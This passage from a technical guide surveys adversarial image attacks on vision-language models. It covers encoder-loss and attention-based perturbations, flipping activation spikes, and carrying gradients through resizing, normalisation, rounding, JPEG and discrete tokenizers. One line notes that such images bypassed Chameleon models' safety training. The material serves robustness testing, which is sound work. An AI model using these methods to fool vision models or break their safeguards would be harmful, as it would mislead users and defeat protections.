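| TextVQA, questions about text in images (accuracy, %) | 33.3 | 12.9 | 8.1 |
| VQAv2, general questions (accuracy, %) | 66.2 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

Captioning performance drops to almost nothing, but the model keeps more than half of its VQAv2 score. Mei and colleagues found that the model pays more attention to the question and less to the image in VQAv2 than in captioning. Correct guesses on yes-or-no questions probably also raise the score.

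On the full COCO set with LLaVA-1.5-7B, the encoder attack took 8.5 hours. The strongest text-loss attack in the comparison would have taken an estimated 41.9 hours, about five times as long. (The paper's headline figure of an eightfold saving comes from a run with half the steps and twice the budget.) But the text-loss attack did more damage, reducing the caption score to 3.1 and TextVQA accuracy to zero, compared with 7.1 and 10.1% for the encoder attack.

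*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* covers newer and more varied models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, FastVLM-7B and Phi-3.5-Vision. The researchers paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random target images and ran 50 optimization steps on the squared distance. They then used a small language model to judge success by comparing one-sentence descriptions.

With ε = 0.05, untargeted attacks succeeded on 93.0% to 99.8% of images, depending on the model. Targeted attacks succeeded on only 41.2% of pairs for Granite-Vision, 26.4% for FastVLM, 9.2% for Qwen2.5-VL and 2.0% for Phi-3.5-Vision. Raising ε to 0.20 increased the targeted success rate to 25.0% for Qwen2.5-VL, but the rate for Phi-3.5-Vision was still only 1.6%.

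These budgets are large, ranging from about 13/255, more than three times the larger budget in Mei and colleagues' main tests, to 51/255, a fifth of the whole brightness range. The paper calls its perturbations imperceptible, which is hard to believe at 51/255. The untargeted rates also lack a baseline, because the paper doesn't report how often the judge model labels two descriptions as different when the image is unaltered or carries random noise of the same size. Some of the 93% may therefore be false alarms.

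The low targeted rate for Phi-3.5-Vision is equally hard to interpret. It could reflect a robust model or a loss poorly suited to this encoder, and the paper reports no successful text-loss attack on the same model for comparison. The savings in time and memory are clearer. On Qwen2.5-VL, an encoder-only attack took about 100 seconds, while an attack through the full model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. GPU memory use across Qwen2.5-VL and Granite-Vision fell from 35–38 GB to 10–13 GB.

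### Robust encoders produce perturbations that transfer

An encoder attack carries over to any VLM that uses the same encoder. Mei and colleagues also tested how well it carries over to other encoders, including TeCoA and FARE, two versions of CLIP trained on adversarial images. The table gives COCO caption scores, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 in the two LLaVA columns and 16/255 in the other two.

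| Images computed on | LLaVA-1.5-7B with CLIP | LLaVA-1.5-7B with FARE | MiniGPT-4 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (clean images) | 115.5 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 138.5 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.1 | 11.0 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 101.4 |

Adversarial images computed on ordinary CLIP severely degrade the performance of LLaVA with CLIP but barely affect LLaVA with FARE. Images computed on the robust encoders seriously degrade performance in every column of the results table. Mei and colleagues suggest that small, brittle changes don't work on a robust encoder, so the attack has to make larger changes to the features that represent the picture's content, and these changes also affect other encoders. Their plots of feature changes during the attack are consistent with this explanation.

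In the FARE column, attacking FARE directly leaves a score of 48.6, but adversarial images computed on TeCoA lower it to 25.1. An attack with full access to FARE's weights should do at least as well as one computed on a different encoder. The direct attack must therefore have missed much better perturbations within the same budget, so 48.6 overstates FARE's robustness.

### Losses inside the encoder

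A tester can put a loss on any intermediate value that depends smoothly on the pixels. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *VIP*, use the encoder's attention weights to hide one object from a VLM while leaving the rest of the picture readable, as a privacy tool. In each attention layer, patch i receives a weighted sum of value vectors from all patches j. Their loss adds up the weights A(i, j) that every patch gives to the object's patches, plus the lengths of those patches' value vectors V(j):

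loss = Σ over layers and heads of [ Σᵢ Σ_{j in object} A(i, j) + λ Σ_{j in object} ‖V(j)‖ ]

Lowering this sum cuts off the flow of information from the object to later layers. The test used 1,000 images whose main object all three models could detect. After the attack, LLaVA-1.5 detected the object in 1.7% of the images, BLIP-2 in 6.1% and InstructBLIP in 10.5%.

The main runs did not limit the perturbation. When it was limited to 20/255, detection rose to 30.8% for BLIP-2 and 39.6% for InstructBLIP. The objects filled more than 60% of the image on average, so the experiment provides little evidence about hiding a face in a crowd.

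BLIP-2 detected 6.1% of the objects when the loss covered the first 24 layers, but 65.4% when it covered 32. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues found that patches in the earlier layers attend mainly to themselves and their neighbours, a pattern that fades in the deepest layers. In those layers, a token no longer corresponds closely to its own part of the image, so a loss on the object's tokens no longer targets the object specifically.

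### Switching extreme activations on and off

In *Mind the Spike*, Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) used gradients to test an internal state of the language model. Language models form massive activations, or spikes, in which a few channels of a hidden vector take values thousands of times larger than is typical. In text, spikes appear at a fixed position near the start of the input, but in some VLMs they also appear on image tokens, at positions that vary with the image.

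The study covers 25 VLMs with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Its main criterion for a spike is a value at least 1,000 times the median magnitude in the layer. On 300 clean photographs, 15 models never formed a spike on an image token. The other ten formed them on 1.7% to 100% of the images, depending on the model.

In each of these ten models, a single block of the language model writes the spike, and it does so when an image token's vector aligns with a particular direction, the trigger. Ngnawé and colleagues estimate the trigger from the block's weights. Let cᵢ be the cosine between the trigger and image token i as it enters the block, and vᵢ the value on the spike channel as it leaves. To create a spike, the attack maximises

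smax cᵢ + (1/1000) · min( smax vᵢ, 2000 )

and to remove one it minimises the same quantity. Here smax is a smoothed maximum over the image tokens, which lets several tokens receive a gradient where a plain maximum would give it to only one. The first term provides a gradient before any spike exists, and the second takes over once the block begins to write one. The search can start from the unaltered image because this loss doesn't compare the image with itself.

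A budget of 1/255, one brightness level per pixel value, was enough to create or remove spikes in nine of the ten models. In eight of them, the attack created spikes on 53% to 100% of eligible images. It removed spikes on 95% to 100% of eligible images in those eight and in Pixtral-12B, which already forms a spike on almost every image. In the tenth model, Molmo2-8B, removal reached 88% only at a budget of 4/255. Each model's creation and removal rates come from at most 40 images each, and one rate comes from seven.

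The models' yes-or-no answers about the images stayed the same in 93% to 100% of attempts. In one example, the peak ratio rose from 204 to 19,628 and the model still answered "cheese". When Ngnawé and colleagues suppressed the spikes by removing the component that triggers them, 1,599 of 1,600 yes-or-no answers stayed the same across eight models. The state seems to matter very little for such questions, so its instability needn't matter much either. Open-ended answers are a little more sensitive, with accuracy on VQAv2 moving by 0.6 to 4.9 percentage points under attack.

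A single spike can also dominate the squared distance between two hidden states, so an attack that maximises this distance may do little more than switch a spike on.

The gradient in this attack passes through only those blocks in the language model up to the one where the loss is computed, for example block 16 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B, so a step takes less compute than one with a text loss. In most VLMs the question comes after the image and cannot affect the image tokens' states, so the attack does not depend on the prompt. PaliGemma 2 is an exception because its image tokens can attend to the question.

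### Perturbing the embeddings themselves

The methods so far change pixels, even when the loss is computed on an embedding. A tester can also skip the encoder and add a perturbation η directly to the image tokens z, using ∇_z L, the gradient of an output loss with respect to the tokens. Backpropagation to the pixels already computes this gradient, since ∇ₓL = Jᵀ∇_z L, where J is now the Jacobian of the image tokens with respect to the pixels. Testers can also use ∇_z L to see which image tokens the answer depends on most.

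Using the gradient to change the tokens is a different test, because the altered tokens may not correspond to any image. The smallest PaliGemma 2 takes in 150,528 pixel values and produces 256 tokens of 2,304 numbers each, or 589,824 numbers in total. Changing the pixels can produce only a small subset of the possible token values, and a pixel budget of 8/255 limits the changes to a small part of that subset.

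An attacker who edits tokens directly is therefore stronger than one who submits pictures. If a model withstands every token change up to a certain size, it also withstands every pixel attack that changes the tokens by no more than that. A failure under token editing doesn't show that pixels could cause the same failure. To check, the tester can use the altered tokens as the target of an embedding loss and search for an image that produces them.

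To study what determines a spike's position, Ngnawé and colleagues shrank the token vectors for one quarter of the image to a tenth of their length, just before the language model. Across six models, the spike then fell in that quarter in 33% to 79% of the images that had one, compared with 9% to 19% without the edit. This is good evidence that vector length affects the spike's position, but it doesn't show that a small change to a photograph can shrink a token vector tenfold.

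### Large shifts, same answer

An encoder loss measures how far the embedding moved, which can mislead a tester who wants to know whether the answer is wrong. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) applied everyday changes to images, without using gradients, and compared hidden states at the last layer of Qwen3-VL-2B. Shifting the picture left the average cosine similarity near 0.99, yet 6.2% of multiple-choice answers changed. Writing a misleading answer on the picture reduced the similarity to 0.866, almost as much as swapping in an unrelated image did, but about 81% of answers stayed the same.

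Arokiaraj and colleagues tracked the effect of a targeted perturbation through Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At each stage, they applied the model's output layer to the intermediate vectors and recorded the rank of the target word, "coconut", among 152,064 vocabulary entries. Just after the projector, the perturbation had raised the word by 5,724 places on images where the attack worked and by 3,619 on images where it failed. By the last layer of the language model, the word was still 3,754 places above its rank for the unperturbed image in the first group, but 1,580 places below it in the second. They conclude that the language model determines whether the attack succeeds.

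The ranks suggest that the language model can undo a shift in the embedding, but that conclusion is too strong. Resistant images were defined as those on which the encoder loss stayed high, so the encoder had already separated the two groups. The result is also correlational and comes from one model and one target word.

The opposite failure occurs as well. The language model has weaknesses of its own, and a loss that stops at the encoder cannot aim for them. Mei and colleagues compared their encoder loss with a text loss computed for each of three tasks on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Lower scores mean a stronger attack:

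| Loss used in the search | COCO captions | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| (clean images) | 115.5 | 74.5 | 58.9 |
| Text loss on captions | 13.1 | 45.9 | 25.7 |
| Text loss on VQAv2 | 58.5 | 25.3 | 41.7 |
| Text loss on OK-VQA | 43.8 | 53.3 | 14.6 |
| Encoder loss | 7.1 | 38.4 | 21.9 |

On both question-answering tasks, the text loss computed for that task outperforms the encoder loss, by 13 points on VQAv2 and 7 on OK-VQA. The encoder loss outperforms every text loss computed for a different task. Like QAVA's loss on the Q-Former output, it suits a test of whether the model can still use the image at all, but it is too weak to find the worst case for a known question.

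Extending the encoder loss into the language model doesn't close the gap by itself. When Mei and colleagues added all the language model's hidden states to their loss, the COCO score went from 7.1 to 7.3 and the score on a second caption set went from 6.3 to 5.4. The running time nearly quadrupled. The extended loss still rewarded any disturbance of the hidden states, even if the answer stayed correct.

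## Carrying the gradient through image preprocessing

The attacks described so far treat the image as the array of numbers that enters the network. But a person who sends a photograph to a VLM controls a file, which the image processor converts into that array. In most VLM code, backpropagation stops at the processor's output, `pixel_values`, so a tester who wants the gradient with respect to the original photograph has to carry it back through the preprocessing steps.

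Let r be the decoded photograph, with brightness levels from 0 to 255, and let T be the preprocessing, so that pixel_values is p = T(r). The chain rule gives

∇ᵣL = Jᵀ ∇ₚL

where J holds the derivative of every entry of pixel_values with respect to every brightness value in the photograph.

### What each gradient can test

If the photograph is already the size the model expects, such as 224 × 224 pixels for the smallest PaliGemma 2, the gradients with respect to the photograph and to pixel_values differ only by a constant factor in each colour channel. The tester can then attack pixel_values and convert the result directly back into a picture.

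For other models, an altered pixel_values array may not correspond to any image. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder reads video frames in pairs, so its processor turns a still photograph into two identical frames. A 224 × 224 photograph becomes 256 rows of 1,176 numbers, or 301,056 in total, twice as many as the photograph contains. PGD on pixel_values can push the two copies of a pixel in opposite directions, giving an array that no photograph could produce. Updating the photograph instead keeps the copies identical, and the gradient at each of its pixels is the sum of the gradients at the two copies.

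An attack on pixel_values tests only the network, which is enough for comparing two encoders or checking whether a training run made a model more robust. To test what someone who uploads a file could achieve, the attack has to change the photograph itself, and this requires a usable derivative for every preprocessing step between the photograph and pixel_values.

### Decoding and colour conversion

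Decoding turns the bytes of a PNG or JPEG file into an array of pixel values. The bytes are discrete, and changing one can corrupt the whole picture, so a derivative with respect to the file is useless. Testers instead start from the decoded array and write a new file at the end.

Colour conversion leaves an ordinary RGB photograph unchanged, so the conversion's derivative is 1. For a greyscale picture, such as an X-ray, the processor copies each value into three channels, so the gradient with respect to the grey value is the sum of the three channel gradients. Optimising the channels separately would produce a coloured X-ray, which a person would notice at once.

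The gradient for a transparent image depends on how the software handles opacity. If it blends a colour c with a background b according to an opacity a, the result is a·c + (1 − a)·b and the derivative with respect to c is a. The basic RGB conversion in Pillow, the standard Python imaging library, discards the opacity, so the derivative is 1 even where the image is fully transparent, and the model receives colours that a person viewing the file cannot see. A GIF stores each pixel as an index into a table of colours. An index has no useful derivative, so the tester converts the file to RGB first.

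### Resizing

Resizing looks more complicated than it is. Each output value is a weighted sum of input values, and the weights depend only on the two image sizes and the choice of filter. For one colour channel X, resizing computes Y = A X Bᵀ, where A holds the vertical weights and B the horizontal ones. The gradient travels back through the same weights:

∇_X L = Aᵀ (∇_Y L) B

Suppose the processor reduces a photograph from 896 × 896 to 224 × 224 pixels by area averaging. Each output pixel is the mean of a 4 × 4 block of input pixels, so if the gradient at an output pixel is g, each of the 16 input pixels in its block receives g/16.

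Plain bilinear interpolation samples the photograph at a single point for each output pixel. Counting from zero, output pixel i has its centre at input position 4(i + ½) − ½ = 4i + 1.5, halfway between pixels 4i + 1 and 4i + 2. The same holds along the other axis, so the sample is the average of the four pixels in the middle of the block. Each of these four receives a gradient of g/4, and the other 12 receive zero.

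Skipping 12 of every 16 pixels produces jagged edges and false patterns, known as aliasing. Antialiasing prevents this by widening the filter as the reduction grows, so it also reaches into neighbouring blocks. The table shows, for a fourfold reduction, the share of an output pixel's weight that falls on each group of input pixels. Each row adds to 100%.

| Filter | Middle 4 pixels of the block | Other 12 pixels | Outside the block |
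|---|---|---|---|
| Area averaging | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Bilinear, no antialiasing | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Bilinear, antialiased | 19% | 37% | 44% |
| Bicubic, antialiased | 23% | 48% | 28% (some weights negative) |

If a tester computes the gradient with one resizing filter and the target model uses another, most of the perturbation can be lost. With unantialiased bilinear sampling, the gradient is zero at 12 of 16 pixels, so PGD never changes them. If the other four all rise by 8 brightness levels, the output pixel in the tester's copy of the pipeline also rises by 8. If the real processor uses antialiased bicubic filtering, the output pixel rises by only about 1.9 for the same file, apart from small contributions from neighbouring blocks. The attack then succeeds in the copy but fails on the real model, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the model is robust.

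This mistake is easy to make in PyTorch, the library on which most open VLM code runs, because its general interpolation function leaves antialiasing off by default. PyTorch states that with the option on, the function matches Pillow's results when shrinking an image. Pillow always antialiases bilinear and bicubic resizing, as PyTorch notes in the documentation of a separate resizing function. An older version of that page, PyTorch's *Resize*, warns that the discrepancy may cause significant differences in a network's performance, even without an attacker. The antialiased operation also has a backward pass, so testers can use it and still get a gradient.

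Bicubic filters have negative weights, so an output pixel can change by more than any of the input pixels did. In the fourfold reduction above, the absolute values of the weights add up to about 1.37. If the pixels with positive weights rise by 8 levels and those with negative weights fall by 8, the output rises by about 11. A test that limits changes to 8 levels at pixel_values therefore misses some changes that an 8-level limit on the file would allow. Area averaging and bilinear filters have no negative weights, so their output can't change by more than the largest change in the input.

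The other effect is overshoot next to sharp edges. A bicubic sample taken on the white side of a black-and-white edge, a quarter of the way from the first white pixel to the second, comes to about 273, which is brighter than white (255). PyTorch clips such values when it resizes 8-bit images but not when it resizes floating-point ones. The derivative is zero where clipping occurs, so a floating-point copy of the preprocessing that omits clipping produces both a wrong value and a gradient that should be zero but isn't.

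### Rescaling, normalising and the budget

The next two steps are simple arithmetic. Hugging Face's *Image Processor*, the reference page for this part of Transformers, defines rescaling as multiplication by a constant, usually 1/255, and normalising as subtracting a mean μ and dividing by a standard deviation σ. For a brightness level r,

z = (r/255 − μ) / σ

and the derivative of z with respect to r is 1/(255σ). This is a positive constant, so neither step can change the sign of a gradient entry. A sign-based attack moves every value in the same direction whether the tester computes the gradient before or after these steps.

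The size of the allowed movement does change. A budget of 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale becomes 8/(255σ) after normalisation, and CLIP, like many models built on its encoder, uses a different σ for each channel:

| Channel | σ | 8/255 after normalisation | Brightness levels allowed by a limit of 8/255 on normalised values | Normalised black and white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.2686 | 0.117 | 2.1 | −1.79 and 1.93 |
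| Green | 0.2613 | 0.120 | 2.1 | −1.75 and 2.07 |
| Blue | 0.2758 | 0.114 | 2.2 | −1.48 and 2.15 |

Applying ε = 8/255 directly to the normalised values therefore gives the attacker only about 2 brightness levels instead of 8, so the model will look much more robust than it would at the stated budget. A single limit of 0.117 for all three channels is closer, with 7.8 levels in green and 8.2 in blue, but it does not suit models with a different σ. Qwen3-VL uses σ = 0.5 in every channel, so 8/255 becomes 0.063 and a limit of 0.117 would allow almost 15 levels. Comparing the two models at equal normalised limits would favour the one with CLIP's constants.

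The projection must also keep pixel values between black and white. Code written for images between 0 and 1 often ends each step by clipping to that range. On CLIP-normalised values, this would squeeze the red channel into levels 123 to 191, badly distorting the photograph even without an attack. The correct limits for each channel are in the last column of the table. The simplest way to avoid both errors is to keep the perturbation and its limits on the 0-to-1 scale and make normalisation the first operation of the differentiable model.

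A related error is scaling the image twice. Hugging Face's processors are designed for pixel values from 0 to 255 and divide them by 255 unless the caller turns rescaling off. If the tester passes an image already scaled from 0 to 1, the processor divides by 255 again and white becomes 1/255. Transformers logs a warning but doesn't stop, so the tester gets a valid gradient for an almost black image.

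### Tiles, patches and image size

Cutting an image into patches only rearranges its pixel values. Each output value equals one input value, so the derivative is 1 and the backward pass returns each gradient entry to the position of its original pixel. If the processor pads the image with a constant colour, the padding does not depend on the photograph, so its gradient adds nothing to the photograph's gradient.

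Some processors cut a large picture into tiles, which the encoder reads as separate images. According to Hugging Face's *SmolVLM*, the processor for this small VLM resizes a picture so that its longest edge is 4 × 512, or 2,048, pixels by default. It then cuts the result into 512-pixel squares. A 1,024 × 1,024 photograph grows to 2,048 × 2,048 and fills 16 tiles. An attack on pixel_values would control four values for every one in the file, so it could also find a perturbation that no uploaded photograph can produce.

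Many tiling processors also add a downsampled copy of the whole image. Each pixel then affects the model's output through both its tile and the copy, and its gradient is the sum of the contributions from these two paths. Because the copy is heavily downsampled, the choice of resampling filter matters for it even when the tiles keep the image's full detail.

The number of patches depends on the picture's dimensions. Qwen2.5-VL rounds each side to the nearest multiple of 28 pixels, because its patches are 14 pixels wide and its projector merges them two by two. A photograph 560 pixels wide and 405 high becomes 560 × 392 and gives 20 × 14 = 280 image tokens. With two more rows of pixels, it becomes 560 × 420 and gives 300. The rounding doesn't depend on pixel values, so the grid stays fixed during a search and doesn't interfere with the gradient. It causes problems later if somebody crops the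 finished picture slightly and the model divides it into a different grid.

Qwen2.5-VL also limits the total number of pixels, by default to 12,845,056, though whoever runs the model can change this. vLLM's *Qwen2.5 VL 7B Instruct*, a guide to running the model with that serving program, sets the limit to 1,003,520 for one type of chip. At the default limit, a 4,000 × 3,000 photograph keeps nearly its full size and produces 15,301 image tokens. At the lower limit, the processor shrinks it to 1,148 × 840, which produces 1,230 tokens. That would shrink a perturbation computed at full size by a factor of about 3.5 per side, which the search did not account for.

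*Steal the Patch Size* (2026) describes the same problem with commercial models, whose preprocessing varies. It attributes the poor transfer of perturbations partly to the target model's resizing, which distorts fine patterns.

### A rewritten processor for Qwen2.5-VL

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had to solve this problem in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*. They tested three VLMs that reason in hidden vectors instead of written text, as well as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model all three are based on. Their image attack used PGD for up to 50 steps with a budget of 4/255.

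Researchers found that Qwen2.5-VL's processor blocks the gradient from reaching the image because it converts the image to NumPy arrays, which don't record operations for backpropagation. For the search, they replaced the processor's resizing, normalising and patch-cutting steps with PyTorch versions. For the evaluation, they ran the altered images through the original processor.

Chen and colleagues call their steps "functionally equivalent" to the originals. This is fair for normalising and patch-cutting, which are exact arithmetic that PyTorch can reproduce, but too strong for resizing. Their published code resizes with bilinear interpolation and doesn't turn on antialiasing, while Qwen2.5-VL's configuration specifies bicubic interpolation.

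How much this matters depends on how much the processor resizes the images, and in their tests it resized them little. The images in MMVP, one of their three sets of visual questions, are 224 × 224, and the processor leaves them unchanged because 224 is a multiple of 28. The average image in MMStar is 476 × 384 and becomes 476 × 392. The average in V\*, a set with small details in large pictures, is 1125 × 773 and becomes 1120 × 784. These dimensions change by about 2% or less, so antialiasing hardly matters, although individual images can differ from the average.

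The two filters still treat fine detail differently. If a pattern alternates between lighter and darker at every pixel along a row, bilinear interpolation keeps 50% of its strength and bicubic keeps 69% where the output falls a quarter of a pixel from an input pixel. Both preserve the pattern's direction, so a gradient through the wrong filter would still mostly point the right way. But using the wrong filter would be a serious error for the 4,000 × 3,000 photograph with the lower pixel limit above.

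The mismatch cannot have created false successes, because the original processor produced the final scores. It can only have made the search less efficient, so the models may be somewhat less robust than the reported accuracy under attack suggests. Chen and colleagues don't report how closely the two processors' outputs agreed, which would have settled the question.

Their update formula limits the perturbation but has no step that keeps pixel values between black and white, and the paper doesn't mention rounding to 8 bits, so the results may not carry over exactly to actual image files. They also halved the width and height of the V\* images to fit the backward pass into GPU memory, so those results apply to the smaller versions.

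### Rounding to 8 bits

PGD produces fractional pixel values, but an ordinary image file stores brightness levels as whole numbers. The derivative of rounding is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. If PGD differentiated through the rounding step, the gradient would be zero, so most testers leave that step out and round once at the end.

At a budget of 8/255, rounding does little harm. It moves each value by at most half a level, and the errors are about as likely to help the attack as to hurt it. In the earlier FGSM example, where the loss rose by about 4.7, rounding errors of typical size (0.29 of a level) would change the loss by only about 0.0004. An attack that has barely succeeded may still fail after rounding, which is one reason to continue a few steps past the first success.

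*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* uses budgets as low as 0.002 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is 0.51 of a brightness level in an 8-bit image. An 8-bit file stores only whole levels, so rounding turns a change of this size into a full level, nearly twice the budget, and removes any change below half a level. A test at this budget can still reveal something about the network, but an attacker who has to send an image file at the model's own resolution could not use its results.

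Converting floating-point numbers directly to 8-bit integers usually drops the fraction, which slightly darkens the image and can push a pixel outside the budget. For example, if the original level is 100 and the budget is 8, the lowest allowed value is 92. That value may be stored as 91.99999, which becomes 91 when the fraction is dropped. If the original levels and the budget are whole numbers, rounding to the nearest level instead always keeps the value within the allowed range.

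If a search starts from an unaltered 8-bit image and takes the one-level steps that Kurakin and colleagues used, it produces only valid 8-bit images, so the final rounding changes nothing. These steps make the search coarser, which matters when the budget is only one or two levels. Testers who need finer steps can round during the forward pass and use a simple substitute gradient during the backward pass, treating the derivative of rounding as 1.

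Rounding can also happen inside the image processor. Pillow resizes an 8-bit image into another 8-bit image, so it rounds the result before normalisation. After a large reduction in size, a perturbation may change an output pixel by only a fraction of a level, which rounding either removes or enlarges to a full level. A floating-point copy of the resizing step keeps the fraction, so it gives the network a slightly different input.

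### File compression

PNG files preserve the exact pixel levels that the tester saved, but JPEG files generally don't. JPEG converts the colours to one brightness and two colour channels, often halves the resolution of the colour channels, and divides each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. It describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from uniform to very fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. Only the rounding is nonlinear, and it is coarse for fine patterns because people hardly notice them.

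JPEG compression can keep or erase a change of 4 levels to a uniform grey block, depending on the pattern of the change. The step sizes here come from the example table in the JPEG standard, which common software uses at quality 50. If all 64 pixels become 4 levels brighter, the strength of the uniform pattern rises by 32. That is exactly two steps of 16, so the change survives in full. If the pixels instead alternate between 4 levels brighter and 4 levels darker, like a chessboard, the largest effect is a change of about 26 in the strength of the finest pattern. The step for that pattern is 99, so a change below 49.5 rounds to zero. The changes to the other patterns are also less than half a step, so the chessboard is lost from the file.

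A perturbation that depends on such fine detail can work as a PNG and fail after a website recompresses it. The outcome is less certain in a photograph with more texture, because some pattern strengths already lie near a rounding boundary and a small change can move them across it. A tester studying attacks through a particular website has to run the picture through that site's compression. To find perturbations that survive, the search can include a smooth approximation of JPEG, though this adds computation to each step and the approximation introduces its own errors.

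### Testing the pipeline before trusting the attack

Even an official image processor can change without warning. In April 2026, Hugging Face fixed a fault that a code refactor had introduced into SmolVLM's video processor. According to *Fix SmolVLM video processor resize using wrong interpolation after backend refactor*, the resizing function silently ignored the requested filter and used bilinear interpolation, which changed pixel_values by about 0.36. The note doesn't state whether this was an average or a maximum. For comparison, an attacker's full perturbation budget of 8/255 is about 0.12 after CLIP normalisation.

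A tester can catch most such errors by checking the differentiable copy against the original processor, in this order:

1. Run a few dozen unaltered images through both pipelines. Include some that need a large reduction, some that need enlarging and some with awkward dimensions. The arrays must have the same shape and the same patch grid. Then compare the values, looking at the largest difference as well as the mean. With CLIP's constants, one brightness level is worth about 0.015, and differences much larger than that point to a wrong filter, range or channel order.

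2. Repeat the comparison with perturbed images, and look at how much each pipeline's output changes when the perturbation is added. Ordinary photographs are fairly smooth, so two filters can agree closely on them and still treat a fine perturbation very differently.

3. Check the gradient itself. Raise a small square of the photograph by one level, run the original processor and the model, and compare the change in the loss with the sum of the gradient entries for that square. The two should roughly agree over several squares. This check works best in 32-bit arithmetic, since a 16-bit loss may be too coarse to register the change.

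4. After the attack, round the image to whole levels, save it as a PNG and load it again. Confirm that its dimensions are unchanged and that no value differs from the original photograph by more than the budget.

5. Put the reloaded file through the original processor and let the model generate its answer freely. Treat the unaltered photograph in exactly the same way, as a control. If the attack is meant to survive JPEG compression, the control has to go through JPEG as well, because compression alone can change an answer about small print.

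The last two steps need to be repeated for every relevant system. vLLM replaces some models' image processors with its own versions, so an image file that works through Transformers may produce different input for the same weights in vLLM.

It helps to record an attack's success rate in the differentiable copy, after rounding in that copy, and after the original processor reads the saved file. Suppose the attack succeeds on 90 of 100 images in the copy, 89 after rounding, and 35 through the original processor. Rounding is then a minor problem, and the tester should look for a difference in resizing before drawing any conclusion about the model.

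## Discrete image tokens and other steps without a usable gradient

Some steps between the image and the model's answer have no usable gradient but, unlike rounding to 8 bits, are too important to leave out of the search. Some models convert the image into discrete codes, some systems transform it at random, and many companies offer no gradient access. In these cases, the tester has to estimate the gradient.

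### Vector quantisation

The VLMs described so far pass continuous vectors to the language model. Chameleon, Emu3 and some other models instead use a discrete image tokenizer, which converts an image into codes from a fixed list, like the tokens in a text vocabulary. The language model can then take image codes as input and generate them, and a decoder turns the generated codes into an image.

The usual method is vector quantisation, which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, built into a neural network for images, audio and video. An encoder produces a vector h for each position in the image, and the quantiser replaces it with the nearest of K vectors e₁, …, e_K in a learned codebook:

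k = argminⱼ ‖h − eⱼ‖, z = e_k

TiTok, a discrete image tokenizer, has a codebook of 8,192 vectors with 64 numbers each and represents a 256 × 256 image with 128 codes.

Suppose a codebook has only two entries, the numbers 0 and 1, and h = 0.40 for some patch. The nearest entry is 0, so z = 0. If a brighter pixel raises h to 0.41 or 0.49, z is still 0, but just above 0.50 it jumps to 1. As with rounding, the derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives along the path from the loss to the pixel, so a single zero makes the whole product zero. PGD never changes the image, although a modest change could switch the code. A random starting point doesn't help, because the gradient is zero there too.

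### The straight-through estimator

The simplest substitute is to ignore the quantiser during the backward pass. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, call this the straight-through estimator. The forward pass uses the real code z = e_k, and the backward pass treats the derivative of z with respect to h as 1:

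∂L/∂h ≈ ∂L/∂z, computed at z = e_k

In code, testers write z = h + stop(e_k − h), where backpropagation treats the output of stop() as a constant. Then z equals e_k, and its derivative with respect to h is 1.

In the two-entry example, suppose the rest of the model computes the loss L(z) = 2z. The straight-through gradient is 2, so an untargeted attack raises h from 0.40. The loss stays at 0 for several steps, then jumps to 2 when h passes 0.50.

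The error arises because the slope at one codebook entry doesn't determine the loss at the next. For example, if L(z) = 3 + z − 3z², the slope at z = 0 is +1, so the attack raises h again, but switching to z = 1 lowers the loss from 3 to 1. The slope there is −5, so the attack then lowers h, and the search goes back and forth across the boundary. The tester should keep the best image found, which may not be the last one. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes these gradients as biased but effective for training.

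Copying the gradient also requires z and h to have the same dimensions. Some language models take only the index k and look up a vector in their own embedding table. That vector usually has a different dimension from h, so its gradient can't be copied to h.

### A soft choice over the codebook

Agustsson, Mentzer and colleagues (2017), in *Soft-to-Hard Vector Quantization for End-to-End Learning Compressible Representations*, replace the choice of one entry with a weighted average of all of them:

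wⱼ = exp(−σ‖h − eⱼ‖²) / Σᵢ exp(−σ‖h − eᵢ‖²), z = Σⱼ wⱼ eⱼ

Nearer entries get larger weights, and the hardness σ sets how much larger. As σ grows, the weight on the nearest entry approaches 1 and the average approaches the real code. With entries 0 and 1 and h = 0.40, the real code is 0 and the soft version gives:

| Hardness σ | Value of z | Derivative of z with respect to h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
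| 10 | 0.12 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.000000002 | 0.0000004 |

At σ = 1 the gradient is usable, but the rest of the model receives 0.45, a value that no real image can produce. Raising σ to 100 gives the correct value but leaves almost no gradient. The best σ depends on the distance between codebook entries, so it has to be found separately for each tokenizer.

An attack can exploit these in-between values and then fail once the real quantiser is restored. Van den Oord and colleagues had a similar problem in training, where their decoder learned to work with the blended codes, so no real quantisation took place. Agustsson and colleagues raise σ gradually during training. A tester can do the same during a search and use the real quantiser for the final check.

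The weights also work with a language model that looks up codes by index, because they can be used to average the vectors in the model's own embedding table. Rando and colleagues (2024) used a learned continuous approximation of the tokenizer to obtain end-to-end image gradients on Chameleon models. The resulting images often bypassed the models' safety training.

### Backward pass differentiable approximation

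Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) generalises the straight-through idea to any awkward step. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, developed it to test defences that standard gradient attacks could not break. The procedure has three parts:

1. Find a smooth function g that roughly matches the real step f.
2. Run the real step f in the forward pass, so that the loss and everything after f are correct.
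3. Use the derivative of g in place of the derivative of f in the backward pass.

If g is the identity function, this is the straight-through estimator. If g is the soft codebook average, the model receives actual codes and the gradient still depends on the distances to neighbouring entries.

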